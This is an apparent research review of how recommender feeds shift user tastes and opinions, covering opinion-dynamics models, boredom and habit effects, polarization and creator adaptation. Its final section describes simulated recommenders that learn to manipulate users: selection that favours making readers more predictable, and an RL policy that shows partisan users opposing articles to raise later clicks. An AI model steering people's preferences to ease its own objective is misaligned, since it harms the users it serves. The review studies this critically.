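Keeping users away from harmful content outside the platform is another reason to plan for how their tastes change. Chee and colleagues, who had this goal, show that a natural way of planning can fail badly. The platform finds the best feed for the user's current taste, works out what taste that feed would lead to, finds the best feed for the new taste, and so on. Since each step treats the taste as fixed, the penalty for harm again makes no difference, however large it is.

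Chee and colleagues' own method accounts for the feed and the resulting taste together. They report that it performs up to 77% better than a random feed, a figure that comes from science fiction films. In the same genre, it performs 37% better than a policy that assumes fixed tastes. For fantasy films, it barely beats the step-by-step approach, with the same harm probability to three decimal places and slightly fewer clicks. They used only attraction, and leave open what would happen under biased assimilation.

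A bigger problem for random mixtures is that the catalogue may change. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) generalizes Dean and Morgenstern's update and lets creators adapt too. Creators move toward viewers who like their work and away from those who don't. If every creator has some chance of reaching every user, and neither side changes too fast, users and creators almost always end up in one cluster or two opposite ones. Adding a little random content to every feed, a common way to increase diversity, meets the first condition. The theorem doesn't establish how long the clustering takes.

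In simulations with 100 users and 50 creators, Lin and colleagues measured polarization as the average match between creators, ignoring its sign. Polarization reached 1.00, which is complete polarization, when the feed could show any creator. It was 0.50 when the feed chose only from each user's ten best matches, and 0.27 when the feed showed only the single best match, which is about what 50 randomly scattered creators would score.

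Restricting the feed therefore preserved variety across the platform, but variety within each user's recommendations fell from 0.42 to zero. The users avoided splitting into two camps through a process very similar to mode collapse.

This theorem doesn't apply to Dean and Morgenstern's mixture, because the mixture shows each user only selected items. But it assumes a fixed catalogue, and a mixture that balances now may not do so after creators change their content. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) also models creators adapting to a fixed audience while the audience drifts toward them, but in that model social ties counteract the recommender's pull.

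### Users who want their tastes to change

Some people want to protect their tastes. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* cites surveys in which users strategically choose what to consume when given recommendations. But keeping tastes stationary is a strange goal for someone who wants to learn.

Suppose a user would like to enjoy physics lectures but currently finds them slightly off-putting, with lectures 100° from their taste and a match of −0.17. Showing them lectures straight away would push their taste further from the lectures. The platform could instead start with popular science videos, which lie halfway between at 50°. With η = 0.1, ten of these videos bring the user to within 75° of the lectures and raise the match to 0.26, so lectures begin to attract them. Hązła and colleagues argue that much real persuasion works through such intermediate steps. If the plan succeeds,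 the user ends up loving physics, and the stationary-preference score falls from 1 to −0.17. A platform that strictly aimed to keep preferences stationary would therefore prevent the user from learning to enjoy physics.

The user's behaviour can't show which goal is right. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommenders rely on signals that correlate poorly with second-order desires, meaning what people want to want. It draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who held that inferring someone's preferences requires introspection and discussion as well as observed choices. For example, a user who skips a physics lecture may have no interest in the subject, or may wish they had more.

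Keeping tastes stationary is a sensible default for a platform that hasn't asked users what tastes they want, because it limits the platform's influence without requiring a judgement about which tastes are better. If the platform does ask, it can use Dean and Morgenstern's method to aim for a different target, since a random mixture of items can draw a taste toward any direction that the catalogue surrounds closely enough. The method would work the same way if the platform picked the target instead of the user.

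## Boredom, familiarity and habit: models taken from psychology

People can come to like a song they disliked at first, or tire of a favourite. Neither happens in Dean and Morgenstern's model, where repetition only strengthens the reaction a user already has. Curmei and colleagues argue that modellers should start from effects that psychologists have measured. They turned three such effects into equations and simulated how users subject to each effect would respond to the same recommenders.

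### Three effects and their equations

In all three models, the user has a preference vector π, each item has a fixed vector v, and the user's rating of an item is the inner product of π and v plus noise. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast preferences change.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more after encountering them more often. In a 2013 experiment by Hekkert and others, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products in different proportions. Each extra showing raised their ratings by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when it drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In the model, preferences move a fixed fraction of the way toward whatever the feed shows, whether or not the user likes it:

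new π = π + γ(v − π)

Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat behaviour that brings rewards and avoid behaviour that brings bad results. The psychologist B. F. Skinner's rats, for example, pressed a button more and more often when this released food. In the model, the reward is a pleasant surprise. The surprise s is positive when the current rating is above a weighted average of the user's past ratings, and negative when it is below. (The paper's printed formula has the sign reversed, but its text has it right.) Preferences move toward the item after a good surprise and toward its exact opposite after a bad one:

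new π = π + γ·s·(v − π) if s is positive

new π = π + γ·|s|·(−v − π) if s is negative

Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this one is less direct. Much of it comes from animals, and it concerns behaviour rather than preferences.

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency for pleasure to return to a baseline after a change. In experiments, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into the song, and their enjoyment of paintings fell by about 12 points over three short viewings. The update pulls preferences back to a fixed baseline π₀:

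new π = π + γ(π₀ − π)

This equation fits those experiments poorly. Exposure made people tire of the song and the paintings, but the equation has no term for the recommended item, so a user whose baseline includes loving a song would love it just as much after a hundred plays.

### The same recommenders with different users

The simulations used catalogues of 1,000 or 5,000 random items. Under mere exposure, a feed that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating eventually repeated one item, and the user's preferences settled there. A random feed kept users close to indifferent about everything. Feeds that picked at random but favoured items with high predicted ratings moved users through different parts of the catalogue while their ratings stayed fairly steady, which is the prediction a platform could test.

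Operant conditioning instead made the user's preferences oscillate. At first, the top-rated item keeps exceeding the user's expectations, so they like it more. Eventually their expectations rise to match, and a slightly disappointing rating moves their preferences toward the item's opposite. The fall is steep because preferences move in proportion to their distance from the target, and the opposite is much farther away than the item. Suppose the item's vector has length 1 and the user's preferences are 0.9 of the way from zero to the item. They are 0.1 from the item and 1.9 from its opposite, so a bad surprise moves them 19 times as far as an equally large good one. Curmei and colleagues know of no such oscillations in the psychological literature and suggest that the equation may need changing.

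With hedonic adaptation alone, a user's preferences end up at their baseline under every recommender. When hedonic adaptation is combined with either of the other effects, preferences still wander or oscillate, but they stay closer to that baseline.

A platform that tracks only engagement and variety can count steering its users' tastes as an improvement, as a simulation by Curmei and colleagues shows. Their recommender showed users only items lying in the direction their tastes had just moved. For users with fixed tastes, this gave a worse combination of engagement and variety than an ordinary feed. For users whose tastes changed through mere exposure, it improved both, because it kept pushing them on to new tastes.

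### Ten showings of one item

A simple comparison shows how much depends on the choice of effect. Two users both start by rating an item 5 out of 10. One grows fond of it through mere exposure. For a single repeated item, that update moves the rating a fixed fraction of the way toward a ceiling:

new rating = rating + 0.1·(10 − rating)

The other user tires of it. Their equations come from Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, where satiation means the loss of enjoyment that comes from repeated consumption. Satiation s starts at zero and lowers the rating:

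rating = b − λ·s

new s = c·(s + 1) if the feed has just shown the item, or c·s if it has not

Here b is the rating when fresh, λ is how strongly satiation hurts, and c is the share of satiation that remains after each step. With b = 5, λ = 1 and c = 0.8, the ratings are:

| Showing | User who grows fond | User who tires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 5.50 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 5.95 | 3.56 |
| 5 | 6.72 | 2.64 |
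| 10 | 8.06 | 1.54 |

Now suppose the platform considers alternating this item with another that both users would also rate 5 at first. Each item gets five showings, and showing one has no effect on how users feel about the other. The total ratings over ten showings are:

| Feed | User who grows fond | User who tires |
|---|---|---|
| Same item ten times | 67.4 | 27.9 |
| Two items in turn | 59.0 | 41.0 |

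Adding variety lowers one user's total by 8.4 points and raises the other's by 13.2. The two users' first ratings are identical, so the platform can't use them to tell which forecast is right. Whether variety is forecast to help or hurt depends entirely on the psychological assumption the modeller chose.

The same goes for the polarization that Lankireddy and colleagues found, which depends on users drifting toward whatever the algorithm recommends. Users who tired of repeated items would rate them lower, which would push the algorithm toward other items.

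Models can use the same name for an effect but different equations. *Ads that Stick* (Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues, 2025) takes its three effects from Curmei and colleagues, but "operant conditioning" in its model is annoyance from overexposure. Every earlier ad reduces the value of the next one by an amount proportional to δ^(time between them), so a pleasant ad can't reinforce anything through this term. The best schedule spreads ads almost evenly if annoyance fades quickly, but puts more of them at the very beginning and end if it fades slowly.

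Darmasubramanian and colleagues cite Curmei and colleagues for a real-world δ of 0.98. But Curmei and colleagues didn't test their models on data, and their δ measures how quickly past ratings stop affecting a user's expectations, which is a different quantity.

### Rest and rotation

In the satiation model, an item regains its appeal when the feed stops showing it. If the tired user in the example gets a five-step break after the tenth showing, their next rating is 3.83, and after a ten-step break it is 4.62. In the attention-span example from the start of this report, by contrast, attention to the whole feed faded.

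Liu and colleagues prove that if all items have the same b, λ and c, and there is no noise, the best policy is to show them in rotation. A myopic policy also rotates them, since the item shown least recently is always the most appealing.

If the items differ, a myopic policy can miss the highest total reward. Suppose item A is worth 5.75 when fresh and item B is worth 5, with λ = 1 and c = 0.5 for both. Over three steps, a myopic policy shows A twice, for 5.75 and 5.25, and then either item for 5, a total of 16. Showing A, then B, then A again yields 5.75 + 5 + 5.5 = 16.25, because A partly recovers while B is shown.

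The computing time for exact planning grows quickly. With five items and 30 steps, finding the best sequence took 1,610 seconds, while planning up to 15 steps at a time took at most two seconds and gave similar results. A platform would also have to learn the model's parameters, including how quickly users get bored. Liu and colleagues' algorithm estimates these by showing each item many times in a row, so it has to bore users to learn them.

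In this model, satiation doesn't spread between similar items, although Liu and colleagues point out that someone sick of one pizzeria would probably avoid another. They also say that preferences could plausibly change in other ways, such as through brand loyalty, where repetition makes a product more appealing.

### A test with comics

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's enjoyment of a type of content stays fixed as recommendations continue. The researchers recruited US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed data from the 316 who completed the study and passed attention checks. Each participant read 50 comics in under half an hour and rated each one from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series: a conservative political series, a liberal political series, a series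 about family life, a series about office life and a gag series.

The main comparison involved 78 of these people. Forty saw the five series in rotation, while 38 saw ten comics from one series, then ten from the next, and so on. Both groups read the same 50 comics, in the same order within each series. If enjoyment of each series were fixed, the two groups' average ratings should have been about equal.

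| Series | Rotation minus blocks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Political (liberal) | 0.57 | below 0.001 |
| Political (conservative) | 0.45 | 0.004 |
| Family | 0.29 | 0.025 |
| Gag | 0.13 | 0.275 |
| Office | 0.05 | 0.694 |

Liu and colleagues count the top three differences as significant, after a correction that allows a 10% chance of any false positive across the five tests. At the more usual 5%, the difference for the family series would not be significant. They also treat one person's ratings as independent when calculating the confidence intervals for each series. Some people rate everything generously, so these intervals are too narrow. Total ratings averaged 316.5 with rotation and 301.6 with blocks, but the reported 95% intervals, 216 to 417 and 201 to 427, overlap almost completely.

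The results also differed by how often people read comics. The 33 daily readers gave higher ratings in blocks, by 0.4 to 0.7 points depending on the series, while the other 45 people gave higher ratings in rotation, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. If this is right, a feed change could please one group and annoy the other. But these subgroups had only 16 to 23 people per condition, and a few generous raters could shift all five series in the same direction.

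The experiment gives moderate evidence that ratings depend on the order of recommendations, but doesn't establish which update is right. Satiation could explain the higher ratings in rotation, but so could general tiredness, since people read a series shown in a single block near the end only when they are most tired. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reading 50 comics in one sitting is unusual and may itself have caused boredom.

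### Evidence from music and short video

Music streaming offers much longer records of repetition. *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023) studied listeners on the music service Deezer and criticized Curmei and colleagues' mere-exposure update. Moving a user's whole preference vector toward the Rolling Stones can move it away from the Beatles, though people can easily like both. The update also omits the later decline in interest that psychologists usually find.

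People who encountered a newly released track 17 to 50 times had about a 62% chance of playing most of it at first. That chance rose with repeated encounters and then fell. For people with 5 to 16 encounters, it fell from the start. In earlier work, the same researchers had found a steady decline for classic rock, which many listeners already know. A mere-exposure model, which predicts that liking rises with exposure, may therefore predict the right direction of change for new songs but not for old ones.

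An alternative model changes only the distance between the user and the song. Each listen reduces the distance, and the effect fades as the user forgets. Interest is highest at moderate familiarity, so the same rule can make a user grow fond of a song and then bored with it.

*Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) is a larger analysis, covering about 11 million interactions from 40,600 Deezer users. The chance that a user would listen to a song for at least 30 seconds rather than skip it peaked at around ten previous plays and then declined. Users were also unusually likely to listen if they had just played the song or had last played it about 24 hours earlier.

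The rise could happen without anyone growing fonder of a song, because people who dislike it stop playing it, which raises the average among those who remain. This selection works against the later decline, so the decline is better evidence of boredom. However, Sguerra and colleagues left out the 1% of cases where someone played a song more than 57 times, which may make the decline look steeper than it is.

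For short video, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, borrowed the economists' idea that past consumption builds up a stock of habit. They fitted the following equation to two datasets, one with 10,000 volunteers and one with 1,411 users of Kuaishou:

score = aC − ½bC² + wCT

C is the logarithm of the time spent on the current video, T is the stock from earlier videos in the session, and w is the strength of the habit. In both datasets, w was positive on average. Xu and colleagues report that the appeal of watching grows for 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 minutes in the other before fatigue sets in.

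The equation doesn't support that account. When w is positive, a larger stock always raises the score, so accumulated watching can't cause fatigue in this equation. Xu and colleagues calculate the turning point from a/b, but this is the value of C at which the score would peak for someone with no stock. The score adds the predicted chance of a click to the fraction of the video watched, so it doesn't measure enjoyment directly, and watch time is part of both the outcome and the variables meant to explain it.

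Another weakness of the music and video datasets is that nobody randomly assigned how often people encountered an item. A streaming service could do this with new songs by playing a song twice to some listeners and ten times to others, then comparing how often each group chose to play it afterwards. Because the groups would start out alike, a higher rate in the ten-play group would be evidence of growing fondness, and a lower rate would be evidence of boredom.

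## From one reader to a population: models of opinion and polarization

Whether a feed polarizes a society depends on how its effects on individuals add up and on how those individuals affect each other. Modellers started with a single reader and later added many readers, friendships, and creators who adapt to their audience. Most describe an opinion as a number between −1 (fully against) and 1 (fully in favour).

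### One reader and two kinds of news

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled a reader who receives one article at a time about a single issue, such as immigration. Each article has a position p of either +1 or −1. After seeing it, the reader's opinion x becomes

x(t+1) = α·x(0) + β·x(t) + γ·p(t)

The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. They set how much the reader's starting view, current opinion and latest article count. The reader clicks on the article with probability

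½ + ½·x(t)·p(t)

A reader at 0.3 therefore clicks on 65% of positive articles and 35% of negative ones. This confirmation bias affects only the clicks. The headline alone changes the reader's opinion, by the same rule whether or not they click. Rossi and colleagues designed the model this way so that any bias in how the opinion develops must come from the feed.

The recommender compares the share of clicks that each position has earned so far. It shows the leading position with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε, which is 0.05 in most of the simulations. At ε = 0.5 the feed is random. If one position stays in the lead, the reader's average opinion settles at

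[α·x(0) ± γ(1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ)

with a plus sign if positive articles lead and a minus sign if negative ones do. For a reader who starts at 0.3, with α and γ both 0.15, this gives:

| ε | Opinion if positive leads | Click rate | Opinion if negative leads | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 77.0% | −0.30 | 63.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 60.0% | −0.10 | 52.5% |
| 0.50 (random) | 0.15 | 50.0% | 0.15 | 50.0% |

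The random feed makes this reader more moderate, because balanced news pulls every opinion toward zero. Compared with that baseline, personalization at ε = 0.05 moves the reader's opinion by 0.45 in one direction or the other.

The feed can also move the reader to the side opposite their starting opinion. It begins with one article of each kind, and there is about a 13% chance that this reader clicks only on the negative one. The feed then fills with negative news, which can shift the reader's opinion until they prefer it. With these weights, anyone who starts between −0.9 and 0.9 can end up on either side.

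Here β is 0.7, so each article moves the reader's opinion 30% of the remaining distance to its final value, which is implausibly fast for views on immigration. The final opinions depend only on the ratio of γ to α, so a reader who changed a hundred times more slowly would have the same two possible endpoints. But the recommender would have time to learn the reader's original leaning, and would probably settle on the wrong side much less often.

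More randomness reduces both the effect on opinion and the number of clicks. The shift in opinion relative to a random feed is proportional to 1 − 2ε. For a reader who starts at zero, the gain in clicks is proportional to the square of that shift, so a platform that halves the shift loses three quarters of the extra clicks. Rossi and colleagues show that the relation between the shift and the gain in clicks depends only on the reader, so no choice of ε can avoid the trade-off.

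Much of the extremism comes from the catalogue, which contains only extreme articles. If the feed kept showing an article at 0.3, a reader who started at 0.3 would stay there.

### When people move and the poll doesn't

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, applied the same opinion update to a large population and let articles take any position. Their recommender repeats whichever item has received the best response so far and tries a new random item at fixed intervals.

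They found that a feed can change many individual opinions without changing the overall distribution. Consider the extreme case where the recommender never tries a second item and readers' starting views have no lasting pull (α = 0). Each person's opinion then moves all the way to the first item they happened to see. Suppose 30 of 100 people are against a policy, 40 are neutral and 30 are in favour, and the first items have the same mix. On average, the result is:

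| Original view | Ends against | Ends neutral | Ends in favour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 9 | 12 | 9 | 30 |
| Neutral | 12 | 16 | 12 | 40 |
| In favour | 9 | 12 | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

Polls taken before and after would both show 30, 40 and 30, even though 66 people changed their minds in between and 18 of those moved from one side to the other. An experiment that compared only the average opinions of people with and without this feed would also show no effect. To detect these changes, researchers would have to question the same people twice and check whether first answers predicted second answers less well than in the control group.

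If people's starting views have a lasting influence on their opinions, the spread of opinions across the population can narrow even while individuals' opinions change a lot. With α = 0.1, β = 0.7 and bell-shaped distributions, the spread shrinks by about 25%, while the typical person's opinion moves by 0.94 of the original standard deviation.

Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated feeds that explore, because a recommender that never reacts to its users is hardly personalized. When users' starting views had little influence, the settings with the largest changes in individual opinions tended to have the smallest changes in the population's distribution of opinions. This pattern faded as that influence grew. They scaled each measure to its own maximum, so these results don't show how large the individual changes were compared with the population's.

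At the other extreme, a feed that picks a new random item every time tends to produce a distribution of opinions with a single peak, even if the items come from two opposed camps, because each person averages over many items from both. With α = 0 and β = 0.8, the final opinions have a third of the feed's spread.

### Adding friends

People also influence one another. The standard way to model this comes from Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, who published it in 1990. In their model, each person's new opinion is a mixture of the opinions around them and the view they started with:

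xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − λᵢ)·Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·xⱼ(t) + λᵢ·xᵢ(0)

Here λᵢ is person i's stubbornness, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to person j's opinion. The weights add up to 1 and include the weight that people give to their own current opinion. A recommender enters as one more voice, with stance cᵢ(t) and weight bᵢ:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − λᵢ)·[Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·xⱼ(t) + bᵢ·cᵢ(t)] + λᵢ·xᵢ(0)

All the weights inside the square brackets now add up to 1. Without friends, this is the update that Rossi and colleagues used.

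Suppose Ana starts at 0.5 and her feed always shows her items at 1. Her stubbornness is 0.2 and the feed's weight is 0.25. If she has no friends and gives the remaining 0.75 to her own opinion, she ends up at 0.75. If she instead keeps 0.5 for her own opinion and gives 0.25 to Ben, who starts at −0.5, has a feed at −1 and gives her the same weight in return, she ends up at 0.375, which is more moderate than where she started. But if Ben starts at 0.5 and gets the same feed as Ana, she ends up at 0.75 again, because friends weaken the recommender's effect only if their opinions pull the user in the other direction.

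*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* includes a theorem that strengthening either social influence or the feed's influence weakens the other. This follows mostly from making the weights add up to 1. It would be more useful to know whether real friends disagree enough to matter.

### Which populations polarize

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated 500 users of a TikTok-like feed. There are no friendships, but users affect each other through what becomes popular. A user who sees an item with stance c watches a fraction w of it, and their opinion becomes

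x(t+1) = s·[w·c + (1 − w)·x(t)] + (1 − s)·x(0)

with w = 1 / (1 + e^(−5·x(t)·c)) and a susceptibility s of 0.9. People therefore watch most of a strong statement they agree with and very little of one they oppose. The recommender scores each stance by how often the user has liked it, how much of it they watched, and its share of everyone's recent likes. It picks at random but favours high scores, and a selectivity setting determines how strongly.

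They compared a population concentrated around neutral with one already split into two clusters. With 21 evenly spaced stances available, the neutral population always became more polarized, and the effect grew with selectivity. At high selectivity, its average squared opinion, a measure of extremism, rose by about 69%. The split population became slightly less polarized.

Davidson and Ye conclude that neutral populations are more vulnerable, but the percentages make the difference look bigger than it is. The feed raises the neutral population's average squared opinion by 69%, from about 0.14 to 0.24, which leaves it less divided than the split population was at the start (about 0.27).

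The number of stances on offer matters more. With only the stances −1 and 1 available, both populations split into extremes, and likes and watch time both exceeded 90%. When a single neutral stance was added, the neutral content went viral and drew opinions toward the centre. Between three and nine stances generally reduced polarization, especially when one was exactly neutral. With 11 or more, most users found something close to their own view, and the distribution of opinions barely changed.

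The example of a user whose opinion starts at 0.2 shows why the catalogue has such a large effect. If the feed shows them only items at 1, their opinion settles at 0.92. If it shows them only neutral items, they watch half of each and their opinion settles at 0.04.

Davidson and Ye found that viral content had a similar effect when they varied the feed's weight on popularity in a model with 11 stances. When the weight was below 0.5, the feed mostly followed each user's own history and polarization rose. When it was above 0.5, one item usually spread to everyone and polarization fell.

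This happens because the viral item was almost always neutral or close to it. In the model, the chance of a like depends only on the distance between the user's opinion and the item's stance. A neutral item is never more than 1 away from anyone, while an extreme item can be 2 away, so neutral content has the widest appeal. Davidson and Ye compare it to harmless memes. If outrage earned likes from both sides, or if people shared content to attack it, the most popular item could be extreme and the same popularity weight could drive people apart. Unless there are only two stances, the model also allows just one viral item at a time, so it can't represent two camps with different viral items.

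### Recommending what friends think

The socially aware recommender, a January 2026 design, uses friendships to choose what a user sees. It computes the average opinion of the user and everyone whose influence can reach them within d steps in the network, finds the five creators whose opinions are closest to that average, and picks one of them at random, favouring the closest. With d = 0 the average includes only the user's own opinion, and larger values add friends, then friends of friends, and so on.

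In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators, the d = 0 feed produced distinct clusters of users around creators. Increasing d reduced both clustering and satisfaction, defined as how closely the content matched the user's opinion. The best compromise was d = 3, where clustering had dropped sharply but satisfaction was still high. Raising the average number of connections from 11 to 21 reduced clustering even at d = 0.

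The choice of three steps is unlikely to carry over to other networks, since three steps cover much more of a densely connected network than of a sparse one. A second simulation used a real Facebook network of 4,039 people with invented opinions. The researchers sorted users into 34 communities and gave the members of each one similar starting opinions, so the simulation can't show whether the method would work with the mixture of agreement and disagreement found among real friends.

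### When the best policy has no stable result

Rather than design a feed rule by hand, a platform could compute the best policy for a stated objective, as in Mariano and Frasca's July 2026 analysis. The simplified safety condition given earlier left out their penalty on recommending stances far from the user's current opinion. If that penalty has weight m, the condition for one user and one topic becomes

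p + d + m > (e + 2m)² / (4(k + m))

where, as before, e is the weight on engagement, p on polarization, d on departure from the baseline and k on strong recommendations.

Raising m moves an unsafe objective toward safety only if k + p + d is greater than e. With e = 2, k = 4 and p + d = 0.2, the safety condition fails at m = 0 but holds at m = 0.1. With e = 2, k = 1 and p + d = 0.9, no value of m is enough. Penalizing the distance between recommendation and opinion also rewards agreement between them, which the engagement term already does.

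Mariano and Frasca construct five examples of what can go wrong outside the safe range. In one, the objective reduces to the squared gap between the recommendation and a multiple of the user's opinion. If the multiple is three, the feed brings the gap to zero by always recommending a stance three times as strong as the user's current one, and opinions grow without limit.

In another example, no best policy exists. A user's opinion starts at 1, and lower scores are better. A policy that lets the opinion fade at a rate of 10% per unit of time scores −0.95, and one that lets it fade at 1% scores −0.995. Slower fading always scores better, but stopping the fading entirely scores 0, which is worse than both.

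In a third example, ten connected users hold opinions on two topics. Under the computed policy, their opinions on one topic become more and more extreme, while their opinions on the other stabilize.

Opinions can grow forever here because the model puts no limits on opinions or recommendations, and measures engagement by multiplying the two. In Rossi and colleagues' model, by contrast, the click rate can't exceed 100%. The examples are therefore a warning about badly chosen objectives, not forecasts of how far opinions would go. The policies also assume that the platform knows every user's opinion and the whole social network.

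### Creators who follow their audience

All of these feeds need someone to make the content. In Lin and colleagues' model, introduced earlier, creators adapt to their viewers by this rule:

new v = v + η·(average of ±u over the creator's viewers), rescaled to length 1

Here v is the creator's style and u is a viewer's taste, both written as directions. The sign is plus for viewers who like the creator and minus for those who don't.

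Suppose two creators start at 0° and 60°, two viewers are at 10° and 50°, and we hold the viewers' tastes fixed. If the feed shows both creators to both viewers equally often, both creators are drawn toward the average viewer and end up making content at about 30°. If each viewer sees only the closer creator, the creators settle at 10° and 50°. Showing everyone a wide range of creators gives those creators the same audience, which makes them more alike. Viewers and creators more than 90° apart push each other away, so a second, opposite cluster can form.

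The proof that this ends in one cluster or two opposite ones has two steps. First, once everyone is in such clusters, they stay there. Second, from almost any starting point, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to such clusters. If every creator always has some chance of reaching every user, such a sequence will eventually occur.

The proof shows that polarization eventually happens, but it could take a very long time. With 50 creators, 100 users and the weakly personalized feed from the main simulations, the proof guarantees only that each step of the sequence has a chance of at least about 1 in 10^257. The simulations are better evidence that polarization can happen quickly, since they reached it within 1,000 steps.

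Another standard way to increase variety is to give a bonus to items that differ from what the user has seen recently. Like random content, this doesn't prevent clustering in this model. In a simulation that started from real film ratings, a larger bonus led to more polarization. Weaker personalization also made users and creators polarize faster.

Restricting the feed to each user's best matches works better, but as the earlier results showed, each user then sees almost no variety. With 50 creators and feeds limited to the ten best matches, five separate clusters can persist indefinitely. Requiring a minimum match between creator and user can also help, but only if the minimum is strict. Blocking only the content that users would dislike still led to severe polarization, while requiring creators to be within 45° of the user's taste reduced polarization.

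Polarization also fell when some of a user's features, such as age, couldn't change. Lin and colleagues suggest this as one reason real platforms are less polarized than their theorem predicts.

### Why the remedies conflict

Lin and colleagues' results support narrower feeds, whereas the socially aware recommender reduces clustering by making feeds broader. They differ mainly because the two models treat content that people disagree with differently.

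Models differ on whether opposing content persuades people or alienates them. Suppose a user is slightly against a policy, at −0.2, and repeatedly sees content strongly in favour of it. In a Friedkin-Johnsen model, every item pulls the user's opinion towards it, so with the weights in the first example the user ends up in favour, at 0.4. In Lin and colleagues' model, a user whose match with an item is −0.2 moves away from it until their taste is the exact opposite of the item.

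A platform deciding whether to broaden its feeds would therefore need to know which reaction is more common among its users, and on which topics. More detail about friendships or creators wouldn't settle this.

### What the models leave out

| Model | Main omissions | Real data used |
|---|---|---|
| Rossi and colleagues | Other people, moderate articles | None |
| Lanzetti and colleagues | Friendships, differences in stubbornness | None |
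| Davidson and Ye | Friendships, multiple topics | None |
| *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems* | Repulsion, changing friendships | A Facebook friendship network |
| Mariano and Frasca | Creators, limits on opinions, uncertainty about users | None |
| Lin and colleagues | Friendships, a pull back to original views | Film ratings, for starting positions |

None of these researchers used data to fit the rule for how opinions change. Davidson and Ye point out that the Friedkin-Johnsen model has extensive empirical support as a model of social influence. But treating a stream of videos as another person is an additional assumption, and the weight to give that stream is unknown.

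In Rossi and colleagues' model, much depends on the ratio γ/(α + γ), which compares the pull of the news with the pull of the reader's starting view. A platform could estimate it by giving some users a feed that is 95% positive and others a balanced one. Once opinions had settled, the difference in opinion between the groups would be 0.9 times the ratio. The table for the first reader assumes a ratio of 0.5, which would produce a difference of 0.45. If the measured difference were only 0.02, the ratio would be about 0.02. Personalization would then raise a neutral reader's click rate by about 1 percentage point, compared with 20 points at a ratio of 0.5. In this model, then, platforms have little to gain from shifting opinions if feeds have little influence on them.

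## Forecasting preference shifts before launch: the method of Carroll and colleagues

If feeds influence people, a long-horizon policy can raise engagement by choosing better items or by changing users so that they become easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to forecast such changes from existing logs before the platform launches a new algorithm, and to train recommenders that avoid the unwanted ones.

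### The incentive to make users easier to satisfy

Two earlier simulations showed how a recommender could come to act on this incentive without anyone intending it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender picks an article for the top position, and the reader clicks on something. Readers of that type then become slightly more interested in the kind of article at the top, and they visit more often if they like it.

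The recommender is a small neural network trained only to predict the next click, so this training does not reward planning ahead. Krueger and colleagues added an outer training loop, which ran 20 copies of the recommender side by side. Every ten steps, it replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. The loop therefore selects both for copies that predict well and for copies whose earlier recommendations made their readers more predictable.

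With the loop, accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. Faster learning doesn't fully explain the extra drift, because among recommenders with the same accuracy, those trained with the loop caused more drift once accuracy passed 60%, though they caused less below that. Krueger and colleagues built drift into the simulation, so the experiment is evidence only of what the loop added. They also tried rotating the recommenders among the simulated sites so that none would benefit from its own influence. This worked in simpler tests but not on the news site.

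Many platforms test several versions of an algorithm and keep the one that performs best. This is a similar kind of selection, and it could favour versions that change users even if each version is myopic.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that plans ahead. It recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. When it shows partisan users an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 75%. The evidence for this repulsion effect, discussed earlier, is mixed.

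This means a recommender can get more clicks by manipulating users. For example, one of the simulated users starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. Suppose each right-wing article shown multiplies the 40% by 1.1. (In the simulation the multiplier is random, with an average above 1.) Showing one right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks now but raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article by 4 percentage points, so it increases total expected clicks if at least eight left-wing articles follow. Over 30 recommendations, showing only left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average, while showing seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18.

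The trained policy followed a similar plan. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, and the rest showing them left-wing ones. For right-wing users, it swapped the two kinds of article. The centrist user's tastes couldn't change in this model, and the policy recommended what that user already liked.

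A much simpler policy, which picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever had the best click rate, earned about as many clicks as the trained one. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this to suggest that training can settle on manipulation even when a safer policy does about as well. But about a third of the random articles come from the opposing side, so the simpler policy also polarizes partisan users, though by accident. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the manipulation added to clicks.

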